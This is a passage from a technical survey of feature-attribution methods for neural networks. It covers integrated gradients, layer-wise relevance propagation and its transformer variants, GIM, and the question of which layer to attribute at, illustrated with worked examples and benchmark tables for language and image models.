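Huang and Chan's test addresses a flaw in an earlier one, which kept or removed each word with a probability equal to its score, so methods with higher average scores kept or removed more words. On film reviews, a random attribution kept 80 words on average, Grad-ELLM 62 and the gradient methods about 20. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power that makes the expected fraction of affected words the same for all methods. They measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move, relative to the change from blanking the whole input, and average over fractions from 5 to 95 per cent.

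The table gives averages over five datasets. "Removal" takes out high-scoring words, which should change the output a lot. "Keeping" retains them, which should preserve the output. Higher values are better for both. Llama and Mistral are open language models, and the versions tested have 8 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Llama, removal | Llama, keeping | Mistral, removal | Mistral, keeping |
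|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.487 | 0.520 | 0.454 |
| IG at the input | 0.864 | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.458 |
| Gradient × input | 0.878 | 0.504 | 0.493 | 0.467 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.768 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.427 | 0.499 | 0.365 |

Grad-ELLM leads on removal, by 0.055 over IG on Llama and 0.021 on Mistral, and trails slightly on keeping. The pattern was similar on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, where Grad-ELLM scored 0.420 on removal and 0.593 on keeping, compared with 0.366 and 0.601 for IG.

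Grad-ELLM's lead on the smaller Llama depends mostly on one dataset, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. There it scored 2.398 on removal and IG scored 2.153. Both scores exceed 1 because removing the chosen words changed the output more than blanking everything did. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550 and IG 0.542, and raw attention beats both with 0.567.

Two further choices make the comparison hard to interpret. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for each dataset and model using the same measure they report, and they ran IG with only 16 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed. When Huang and Chan froze the attention weights at their values for the original text, so that removing a word could not redirect attention, IG did better than Grad-ELLM on Llama in both tests (0.511 to 0.500 on removal and 0.571 to 0.566 on keeping).

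A simpler test deletes or inserts words in rank order and records how often the predicted label flips. On Llama, Grad-ELLM scored better than IG on deletion (0.269 to 0.245, higher is better) and worse on insertion (0.175 to 0.153, lower is better). Using the model's actual attention weights instead of the loosened ones improved Grad-ELLM's scores to 0.284 and 0.158. Its speed advantage is more certain. On Llama, it took 0.32 seconds per film review, compared with 6.45 for IG and 45.2 for Value Zeroing.

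### IG-Lens and the contribution of each layer

*IG-Lens* scores only layers, so it avoids the problem of mapping back to words. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output layer directly to an earlier hidden state, skipping the remaining layers. Let $f(h)$ be the probability this gives the predicted token when the hidden state is $h$.

The method draws a path through the hidden states at one position, from a baseline (the average state over the sequence) to the state after the first chosen layer, then to the next, and so on to the final one. The contribution of a layer is the IG along the segment that ends there. By completeness, this is just the change in $f$:

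$$\text{IG}_{L_j} = f(h_{L_j}) - f(h_{L_{j-1}}) .$$

When we add these up, every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only $f(h_{\text{final}}) - f(h_{\text{base}})$ remains.

Here is a three-layer example with invented numbers.

| State | Probability of the predicted token | Contribution of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.02 | |
| After layer 1 | 0.12 | +0.10 |
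| After layer 2 | 0.72 | +0.60 |
| After layer 3 | 0.62 | −0.10 |
| Total | | 0.60 |

The total of 0.60 equals the change from 0.02 to 0.62. The scores depend on which layers we include. If we leave out layer 2, the segment ending at layer 3 starts at 0.12, and layer 3's contribution changes from −0.10 to +0.50.

The integration turns out to be unnecessary, because the result is the difference between successive logit-lens readings and the default version of the method computes no gradients. The method's contribution is to split the probability itself into parts that add up exactly. Earlier additive methods split the logit, and the softmax prevents their parts from adding up to a probability.

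In a test where a small Llama model answered a question about Vietnam's capital, 0.59 of the probability of the second half of "Hanoi" came from the segment ending at layer 16, the last one. The word "capital" got 0.959 from the segment ending at layer 12. That was the first layer chosen, so the segment covers everything from the baseline to layer 12, and the 0.959 can't be attributed to that layer alone.

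None of these scores belongs to an input word, because the state at a position already contains what attention brought there, and the method doesn't trace where it came from. The method also misses a layer's indirect effects. If layer 1 stores a fact at the position of "Vietnam" and attention in layer 2 retrieves it, the probability at the predicted position rises only after layer 2, so the method attributes the increase to layer 2. Nguyen, who developed the method, accepts this limitation in order to get an exact sum.

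*IG-Lens* does not compare its method with input-level attribution or test its faithfulness. Nguyen checked that the sums are exact and proposes testing later whether disabling the layer where the method places a prediction lowers the probability more than disabling other layers does.

### Composing attributions inside a layer

Another way to trace attribution back to the input words would be to measure how each layer moves information between positions and then chain the results. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) tests the first step within single layers of BERT-base, on 1,700 sentences.

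The output of a layer at position $j$ is a vector, but IG attributes a single number, so Suzuki and colleagues apply it to the distance between the output and its value at the baseline. IG gives each input position a share of that distance, and they rescale the shares to add up to 1. They do this for the whole layer, and again in two parts. The first gives each input position's share in the output of each attention head. The second gives each head's share in the layer's final output, after the skip connection and the feed-forward part. Multiplying the two and summing over heads gives a composed attribution, which should match the whole-layer attribution if the decomposition is accurate.

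Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are two words and two heads. Word A has a share of 0.7 in the first head and 0.2 in the second, and the heads have shares of 0.6 and 0.4 in the output. The composed share of A is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.50$, which leaves 0.50 for B. If IG on the whole layer gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, the Euclidean distance between the two attributions is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$.

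In BERT the answers didn't match exactly, and the gap depended on the baseline. Suzuki and colleagues got the smallest average distance, 0.214, with a baseline that replaces every word's state with the state at the target position $j$. Shifting about 15 per cent of the credit from one word to another would produce the same distance. With a baseline of zero for the whole layer, the best distance was 0.769, equivalent to shifting about 54 per cent. They warn against comparing distances between different whole-layer baselines, because the baseline also changes the scale. For the second part of the calculation, switching between two baselines changed the distance by at most about 0.001.

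Some disagreement is expected because the first part measures how far a head's output moves in any direction. It therefore credits a word even for movement that doesn't affect the rest of the layer.

The target-position baseline also gives a better result because it never changes the target's own state, so the target's share is zero in both calculations and they agree on it automatically. When Suzuki and colleagues added an estimate of the missing share to both, the best distance was 0.784. The decomposition is thus most consistent when it leaves out the target's own state, even though a position's own state is usually the largest part of an attention block's output by Kobayashi and colleagues' measure.

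Suzuki and colleagues compared the two calculations one layer at a time and did not test them against input-level attribution. Getting from a middle layer back to the words would take several such steps, and they did not measure how the disagreement grows from one step to the next.

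## Changing the backward rules instead of the layer

The main alternative to stopping at a hidden layer is to run the backward pass all the way to the input, but replace the derivative at troublesome layers with a rule that passes credit back more steadily. Rectified Gradient and DAVE both do this. The largest family of such rules is Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015.

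### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

LRP treats the output score as a fixed amount of "relevance" and hands it down layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. If $a_i$ is the activation of lower unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight into upper unit $j$, and $b_j$ the bias of that unit, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj} + b_j}\, R_j .$$

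The shares of a unit's relevance add up to the original amount, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the biases absorb. This property, called conservation, corresponds to completeness in integrated gradients (IG).

The two-feature network from the first section has hidden activations 3 and 1 and a score of $3 - 2 = 1$, so the hidden units receive relevances of 3 and −2. The first unit's weighted sum consists of 4 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. Its relevance equals this sum, so the shares are also 4 and −1. The second unit's weighted sum of 1 consists of 2 from $x_1$, 1 from $x_2$ and −2 from the bias. Its relevance is −2, so each contribution is multiplied by −2, which gives shares of −4, −2 and 4. In total, $x_1$ gets 0, $x_2$ gets −3 and the bias gets 4.

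These are the gradient × input values again, with the missing 4 now assigned to the bias. Ancona and colleagues had already shown that the basic rule and gradient × input are equivalent in ReLU networks. To get a different map, we have to change how units divide their relevance. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives the general form of a widely used family, the $\alpha\beta$-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+ + b_j^+} - \beta\, \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^- + b_j^-} \right) R_j , \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

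Here $u^+$ is the positive part of a number and $u^-$ the size of its negative part. The rule divides supporting and opposing contributions separately, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each side counts. Software usually adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to each denominator, which absorbs the relevance of units that received very little input. Without $\varepsilon$, the example gives:

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Biases | Total |
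|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule (gradient × input) | 0 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 8/3 | −8/3 | 1 | 1 |

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, every share lies between 0 and 1, so a positive score can't cancel or grow as it moves down through the layers. FG-CAM uses this rule below its starting layer, and excitation backpropagation is the same rule under another name. The rule gives $x_2$ nothing, even though raising $x_2$ lowers the score. All three rows conserve relevance, so we can't use conservation to decide which one describes the network best.

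### Why transformers break conservation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by the standard deviation. The vector $(3, 1)$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so the output is $(1, -1)$. Any other pair whose first entry is larger than its second gives the same output. All the derivatives are zero, and gradient × input therefore attributes zero to both entries, although the first output is 1.

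Longer vectors have nonzero derivatives, but their gradient × activation values still add up to zero, because scaling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged. (This ignores the small constant that software adds to the variance.) The values just before a model's final normalisation therefore add up to zero whatever the logit is. The usual remedy is to treat the standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, the first output becomes $(x_1 - x_2)/2$, and the contributions are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1.

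Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the output is 2, but gradient × input gives 2 to each factor, twice the output in total. DAVE and conservative propagation, a 2022 method by Ali and colleagues, hold the weight constant and give the value all the credit, which leaves no credit for directing attention. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, instead halves the gradient to each factor, so the weight and the value each get 1. It does the same where the network multiplies queries by keys to get the match scores.

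The softmax remains a problem because two match scores of 0 produce weights of 0.5 each, and those weights can't be divided between the scores in proportion to their size when both are zero. AttnLRP uses the softmax's ordinary slope instead and gives up strict conservation. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note this in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, but they chose AttnLRP anyway because they considered it the most faithful method available. It computes the attribution scores in a single backward pass, since its rules amount to gradient × input with some derivatives altered.

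Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to study why language models fail on real benchmarks, including agent tasks with inputs of about 12,000 tokens. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the response, then attributed the difference between the two logits. Unlike a single logit, this difference doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. They found a clean pair of tokens for only about a fifth of 926 failures, and the attributions were informative for only some of those.

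### GIM and attention that repairs itself

A match score can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a form of self-repair inside attention. Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If we remove the match score of either of the first two positions, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. If we remove both, the weight goes to the third position and the output falls to 0.

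The gradient has the same blind spot. Write $s_j$ for the attention weight of position $j$ and $g_j$ for the derivative of the logit with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to the match score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \Big( g_j - \sum_k s_k\, g_k \Big) .$$

The bracket is the difference between what position $j$ contributes and the weighted average of what all positions contribute. When every position with much weight contributes the same thing, this difference is close to zero, and so is the credit that flows back to whatever produced the match scores.

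GIM (gradient interaction modifications) leaves the forward pass unchanged and computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. Suppose the match scores are 6, 6 and 0, with the same values as before. The ordinary derivative for the first score is about 0.0006. At a temperature of 2, the third position's weight rises from 0.001 to about 0.024, and the derivative rises to about 0.006. If the third position had the same value as the others, the derivative would be zero at any temperature.

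Kramár and colleagues instead wanted to predict the effect of changing one component, which really is small in a case of self-repair. Edin and colleagues argue that both positions deserve credit anyway. They borrow an example from Judea Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at once and both are responsible, even though either shot alone would have killed him. They don't extend this argument to backups that start contributing only after something else has been removed. The small value is still the better one for predicting what a single edit would do.

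GIM also freezes the standard deviation in layer normalisation and halves the gradient at products, as AttnLRP does. The table below averages scores across three Llama models on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the output as the highest-ranked tokens are removed, and sufficiency is the average fall as the lowest-ranked tokens are removed.

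| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| IG | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| AttnLRP | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.39 |

AttnLRP already achieves most of the gain over gradient × input and IG. When Edin and colleagues added GIM's changes step by step, freezing the normalisation and halving the gradients improved attributions substantially for every model. The softmax temperature improved them further for most models but sometimes made them worse for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than the others'. Edin and colleagues caution that the temperature affects the backward pass in several ways, so its benefit may not come from undoing self-repair.

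They also scored hidden components one layer at a time. On the smallest Llama model, GIM was clearly better than IG in the early layers, while IG was slightly ahead in the middle and late ones. This is consistent with the idea that modified backward rules help most where the gradient has passed through many layers.

### Relevance patching and Layer-wise Target Propagation

Relevance patching, or RelP, is attribution patching with an LRP-style backward pass. It holds the normalisation's standard deviation and the attention weights constant, halves the gradient at gates, and replaces the slope of each activation function with the function's output divided by its input (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution*).

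The last rule matters because modern language models use smooth activation functions such as SiLU, which is $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$. SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at $x = -1.28$, where its slope is zero, so gradient × input gives 0. The rule instead multiplies the input by the ratio of output to input, 0.22, which gives the full −0.28.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio for gates but describes the backward pass as moving a target. The target starts as the vector that the output layer uses to compute the predicted token's logit. Moving down through the layers, the method adds to this vector what each attention head and neuron would pass on to it if the activations stayed fixed. At the input, a word's score is the inner product of its embedding with the resulting "effective target".

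Where several paths meet in a product, adjustable weights divide the credit, with one set for queries, keys and values and another for the two branches of a gated unit. Each set sums to 1. AttnLRP's half rules correspond to fixed weights of one half for values and one quarter each for queries and keys. Jantsch and colleagues also use AttnLRP's approximation of the softmax, so their method doesn't satisfy completeness either.

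They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by blanking word embeddings. Each score below is the probability of the correct token when only the top-ranked words remain, minus its probability when those words are removed, so higher is better.

| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
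| IG | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weights | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Gradient × input was barely better than chance on two of the three tasks. The new method did best on all three, although plain attention weights came close on the questions. The baselines include no LRP rule, so the results don't show whether adjustable weights improve on AttnLRP.

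### Gradients, IG and relevance rules on the same circuits

Arora and colleagues compared these methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether a ranking of a model's attention heads and MLP blocks identifies the ones the model needs. The benchmark has twelve pairs, each combining one of four language models with a task such as arithmetic or multiple-choice questions. It leaves the top-ranked components unchanged, replaces the values of all the others with those from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains.

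The main score averages this over different numbers of kept components. It can exceed 1, because leaving out components that work against the answer can make the preference stronger than in the full model. A random ranking gets about 0.25. Compactness, which Arora and colleagues added, counts how often the model still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small sets. These are averages on the validation data:

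| Method | Backward passes per example | Main score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| IG, 5 steps | 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| RelP | 1 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP without frozen attention weights | 1 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| GIM | 1 | 1.31 | 0.42 |

AttnLRP and GIM match ten-step IG on the main score with a tenth of the backward passes, but are slightly worse on compactness. Using thirty steps didn't improve IG further. Expected gradients also needs only one pass per example, because it takes the gradient at one random point on the path for each example and the errors average out over a dataset. It scored 1.31 and 0.46. The speed advantage of modified rules is therefore clearest when explaining a single prompt.

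The comparison also suggests that AttnLRP's half rules matter most. RelP and AttnLRP differ mainly in how they treat attention. Letting the ordinary gradient through the match scores raised RelP only from 0.72 to 0.85, but adding the half rules brought it to 1.32. GIM's softmax temperature added nothing on average, but this isn't a clean test because GIM also leaves the activation functions unmodified.

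The gaps were smaller when Arora and colleagues ranked individual MLP neurons instead of whole blocks in one Llama model. Averaged over eight tasks, gradient × input got 1.49, IG 1.47 and AttnLRP 1.63 on the main score, while IG had the best compactness of the three. Their own method, which learns the ranking by gradient descent, got 2.06 when ranking heads and blocks. It trains on nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures, so much of its lead there is expected.

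### Maps that survive random weights

Some modified rules produce clean maps that depend little on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test for this in 2018. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map each time. The classifier's decisions soon become meaningless, so a map that explains them should change too.

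For several modified backward rules, the attribution maps often looked almost the same with random weights as with trained ones, as Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) recount in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces similar images.

In 2020, Sixt and colleagues explained mathematically why LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ loses information from the upper layers. The rule multiplies non-negative matrices, and as the product gets longer, the result depends less on how relevance was distributed at the start. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit in the same position one layer down and 40 per cent to the other. Starting with all the relevance on the first unit gives $(0.6, 0.4)$ after one layer and $(0.504,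 0.496)$ after three. Starting with all of it on the second gives $(0.496, 0.504)$ after three layers, so the map is nearly the same whichever class we ask about. The ordinary gradient becomes noisier with depth because it combines positive and negative weights. This rule avoids that noise but loses the information from the upper layers.

Zheng and colleagues propose a broader explanation that also covers Rectified Gradient and guided backpropagation (a method that passes only positive gradients through each ReLU). All of these rules drop some terms in the backward pass, and the remaining terms always match the activations of the layer below more closely than the full set does. Over many layers, this makes the map look more like the input.

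For example, suppose a layer has eight hidden units with weight vectors spaced evenly around a circle, and the input points to the right. The ReLUs switch off the four units whose weight vectors point left. The other four weight vectors lie at 22.5 and 67.5 degrees above and below the input. Suppose the backward signals from the upper layers are +1 for the two units above the input and −1 for the two below. The ordinary gradient is the sum of the four vectors with these signs, which points straight up, at a right angle to the input. If we drop the negative signals, the sum of the two remaining vectors lies at 45 degrees to the input.

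With many random units, the positive signals come from both sides of the input direction, so their sum points almost exactly along the input. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer, ignoring biases, when the weights are random with mean zero and no preferred direction. Because the alignment doesn't depend on training, randomising the weights doesn't spoil the map.

They conclude that such a map shows the input information the network uses, and that it was a mistake to read it as importance scores. Even on this reading, a map that looks like the photograph under random weights can't show why the trained network preferred one class to another. The argument also concerns rules that discard terms by sign or size, so it doesn't apply directly to AttnLRP and GIM, which keep the signs as applied to language models above.

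Conserving the total hasn't prevented the problem either. *Playing the Network Backward* reports the test on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, using the $\alpha\beta$-rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. After full randomisation, the map still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of all the methods tested.

### Learning a backward pass that keeps information

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) were among those who responded to these failures by trying to reduce the loss of information directly. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, they split each input $x$ into a source signal $s$, which should hold everything related to the prediction, and a remainder $d$, which should be unrelated to it. They then looked for a backward function $g$ that turns the output $Y$ into a signal $S = g(Y)$ sharing as much information as possible with the input $X$.

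A function of the output $Y$ can't contain more information about the input $X$ than $Y$ does, so the best possible $g$ keeps all the information $Y$ has about $X$. Mutual information is hard to estimate for images, so Deng and colleagues minimise the squared difference between $X$ and $g(Y)$ instead. They argue that a signal that reconstructs the input well leaves little uncertainty about it. They train one inverse function per layer, from the top down, each to reconstruct the activations of the layer below. To explain an image, they reuse the pattern of ReLUs that were on in its forward pass.

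They report that the maps change strongly with the class, unlike maps from most modified rules, and remain readable for networks without convolutions. But reconstruction isn't quite the right goal, because a trained decoder can fill in pixels that the network never used. The inverse functions are also learned separately from the classifier, so some of their output may come from the training images rather than the decision.

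### One scheme for gradients and relevance rules

*Playing the Network Backward* puts gradients and the $\alpha\beta$-rules into one framework by treating the backward pass as a two-player game. The players move a token from the output towards the input, one layer per round. At each unit they choose either to stop, which they do when its ReLU is off, or to move the token to a unit in the layer below. The turn passes to the other player when the token crosses a negative weight. A feature's attribution is how often the token arrives there on the first player's turn minus how often it does on the second's, after correcting for the size of the weights.

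In the version that yields the gradient, the token moves at random with probabilities proportional to the sizes of the weights, and a factor at each step restores the original scale. In the two-feature network, the output has weights 1 and −2, so the token goes to $h_1$ with probability 1/3 and to $h_2$ with probability 2/3, and the factor is 3. Continuing in this way, it reaches $x_1$ with a total weight of 2 on the first player's turn and 2 on the second's. The gradient is the difference between these amounts, which is 0, but in the game the two amounts stay separate.

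The $\alpha\beta$-rules need a second version of the game, in which the players choose where to go according to the activations and get a bonus for spreading their choices. A temperature sets the size of the bonus, and at a temperature of 1 the game reproduces the $\alpha\beta$-rule exactly. For attention, the game keeps the attention weights fixed as computed and runs only through the value vectors, as conservative propagation does.

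The game defines a probability for every path, so researchers can also use it to compare two backward passes path by path. In the randomisation test, the paths changed almost completely after the first randomised layer, even where the heat maps stayed similar. The researchers conclude that the information is lost when many paths are summed into one number per pixel. They accept that the maps themselves still fail the test.

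Changing the temperature and other settings gives new attribution methods. The researchers measured localisation on 565 ImageNet images with hand-drawn object outlines, as the share of the attribution that fell inside the outline. They also measured how the class score fell as they altered the 20 per cent of the image that each method ranked highest. A lower score means a more faithful ranking. LRP-$\gamma$ is a variant of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

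| Method on ViT-B/16 | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel removal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| $\alpha\beta$-rule, temperature 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| LRP-$\gamma$ | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Game with tuned settings | 0.711 | 7.48 |

The treatment of attention accounts for part of the gain. With the same settings but ordinary gradients through the attention blocks, localisation was 0.624, below both LRP-$\gamma$ and AttnLRP. The researchers chose the settings that gave the best localisation on 50 separate images, and the method also led on a second dataset without retuning (0.459 against 0.413 for the next-best method).

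But the tuned version ranked pixels less faithfully than both the $\alpha\beta$-rule it started from and AttnLRP. Its low temperature concentrates the attribution on a few patches, mostly on the object. At higher temperatures the maps also show the surroundings that the network used, which count as errors in localisation.

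## When hidden-layer attribution is more faithful

Most studies so far compare a method that goes back to the input, such as IG, with a different method that stops at a late layer, such as Grad-CAM. A gap between their scores can come from the layer, the method or the test. To measure the layer's effect, researchers must change only the layer, and few have done so.

### One method at several depths

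In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele applied eleven attribution methods at three depths of the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18: the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. They enlarged the hidden-layer maps to the size of the image. Their extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), covers seven convolutional networks and adds LRP.

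They scored the maps with the test used for DAVE, which measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct image in a two-by-two grid. The classifier recognised each of the four images on its own with at least 99 per cent confidence.

In the ordinary grid, the correct attribution isn't fully known. If two of the images show dogs of different breeds, the fur of one dog may raise the score for the other's breed, so an attribution that falls on both may be faithful. Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version. They passed the four images through the convolutional layers separately and gave each one its own classification head. Each head's score depends on only one image, so any attribution to the other three is wrong. They also put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners to catch methods that highlight a kind of object whether or not the network used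 it.

On the ordinary grid, IG and gradient × input did badly at the input, with positive attribution almost as likely to fall outside the target image as inside it. Both improved steadily with depth in all seven networks. At the last convolutional layer, they located the target about as well as Grad-CAM, which did badly except near that layer. Much of the usual gap between IG and Grad-CAM on this test therefore comes from applying them at different layers.

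Some differences between methods remained. The raw gradient and guided backpropagation were still noisy at the last layer of the VGG networks, because a max-pooling step follows that layer. In the networks that average their last feature maps, the gradient with respect to those maps is the same at every position, so it can't show which positions matter.

On the disconnected grid, the ranking of methods reversed. IG and gradient × input were nearly perfect at every depth, because the gradient for a disconnected image is exactly zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 4 on both copies and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient is 1 on the top left image and 0 on the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 1/4 and gives each copy $4 \times 1/4 = 1$, so half the attribution falls on an image that can't affect the output. Gradient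 × activation gives 4 to the connected copy and 0 to the disconnected one. LayerCAM also keeps the gradient at each position, and it avoided this problem.

Passing this test is a minimum requirement. The test can't show whether a method divides the credit correctly within the target image, and a very noisy map can pass.

The late layer localises better on the ordinary grid, but in VGG19 its map leaves all sixteen convolutional layers unexplained. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which maps computed near the input explain more of the network in finer detail but locate the object worse. They leave the choice of layer to the user.

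LRP seemed to escape the trade-off, since it located the target well at every depth. Rao and colleagues found that its input maps were good only when the parameter $\gamma$, which gives positive contributions extra weight, was above 0.01. They suggest that when only positive contributions pass down through the convolutional layers, the signs assigned at the last layer survive to the input, so the input map keeps the last layer's localisation. In that case LRP, like FG-CAM, leaves out inhibition in the layers between.

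They also built a network on which such a rule fails badly. For example, a unit might receive 2 from the target image, while two added helper units collect the activations of the disconnected images and contribute 10 and −10. These cancel, so the network's output doesn't change. But the positive-only rule divides the relevance between the contributions of 2 and 10, so five sixths of it goes to images that have no effect.

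### How much of the gain is smoothness

Moving to a later layer removes the lower layers from the backward pass, and it also replaces a fine map with a coarse one that interpolation turns into smooth blobs. Rao and colleagues separated these two effects by blurring the finished input-level maps with a Gaussian filter, which needs no further passes through the network.

The blur greatly improved IG at the input. With the widest filter (a standard deviation of 64 pixels on a 448-pixel image), IG located the target better than last-layer Grad-CAM on both VGG11 and VGG19. The smoothed maps also succeeded and failed on much the same images as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between the localisation scores of each input-level method and those of last-layer Grad-CAM, with a filter standard deviation of 32 pixels.

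| Network | IG | IG, smoothed | Gradient × input | Gradient × input, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

A small example shows why a blur can help so much. Suppose four pixels on the target have attributions of 5, −3, 4 and −4, and four pixels elsewhere have 4, −5, 3 and −4. The test counts only positive values, so the target gets 9 out of 16, or 56 per cent. Averaging within each group first gives $+0.5$ on the target and $-0.5$ elsewhere, so the target gets 100 per cent. The unsmoothed map already contained this regional difference, but speckle of both signs obscured it.

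Smoothing did little to improve gradient × input on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues blame batch normalisation, which centres each unit's values around zero. The sign of a contribution then becomes almost random, and the biases hold the information about whether the unit counted for or against the class. To test this, they added batch normalisation to the VGG networks, and smoothing stopped helping there too. For such networks, computing gradient × activation at a late layer recovers information that smoothing the input map can't, because the activations already include the biases of the layers below.

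The smoothing result agrees with what Muzellec and colleagues found when they filtered the gradient. It also casts some doubt on other evidence for late layers, such as the DIX ablation, which did not include smoothed IG at the input.

### Insertion and deletion prefer different layers

Which layer scores better depends on whether the test is insertion or deletion. The scores below come from *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025), which used ResNet50 and 3,000 ImageNet images and replaced missing pixels with zeros in both tests.

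| Method | Where it takes the gradient | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Input | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Raw gradient | Input | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | Input | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer | 0.563 | 0.139 |

Grad-CAM has by far the best insertion score, and IG has the best deletion score. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer, because the methods also differ in other ways. For example, SmoothGrad and the raw gradient both work at the input, and SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies was enough to raise insertion by 0.138.

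The replacement value also affects the result. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than fifteen attribution methods on a ResNet50 with eleven kinds of replacement, including plain colours, noise, local averages and images with some frequencies removed. The methods' ranking on deletion changed greatly with the replacement, both on the ResNet50 and on a vision transformer.

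Picard and colleagues trace the problem to linear models, where the best attribution method already depends on how features are changed. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 4)$. Replacing a feature with zero changes the score by 3 for $x_1$ and by 4 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ should rank first, as it does with gradient × input. If we instead add noise between 0 and 1, the score changes by three times the noise for $x_1$ and by the noise itself for $x_2$. Ranked by the size of the change, $x_1$ now comes first, as it does with the raw gradient. They state that, for linear models in general, the best methods are gradient × input, IG, RISE and occlusion (which covers parts of the image in turn) when features are replaced with zero, and the raw gradient and SmoothGrad when uniform noise is used.

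The methods' ranking on insertion was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. About 80 per cent of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still far from anything in the training data, judged by the network's own features. On deletion, 80 per cent accumulates while the image is still fairly normal. Insertion therefore favours whichever map makes the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps.

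This probably helps coarse late-layer maps, because the insertion test then restores a connected patch of the object first, whereas with IG at the input it restores scattered pixels. Measurements by Zhang and McMillan are consistent with this. They compared the activations of ResNet50's last block during the insertion test with those for the intact image. The average cosine similarity was 0.708 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights positions unequally when it averages the gradient, and 0.485 for IG. A low insertion score for IG may partly reflect how the network handles speckled images.

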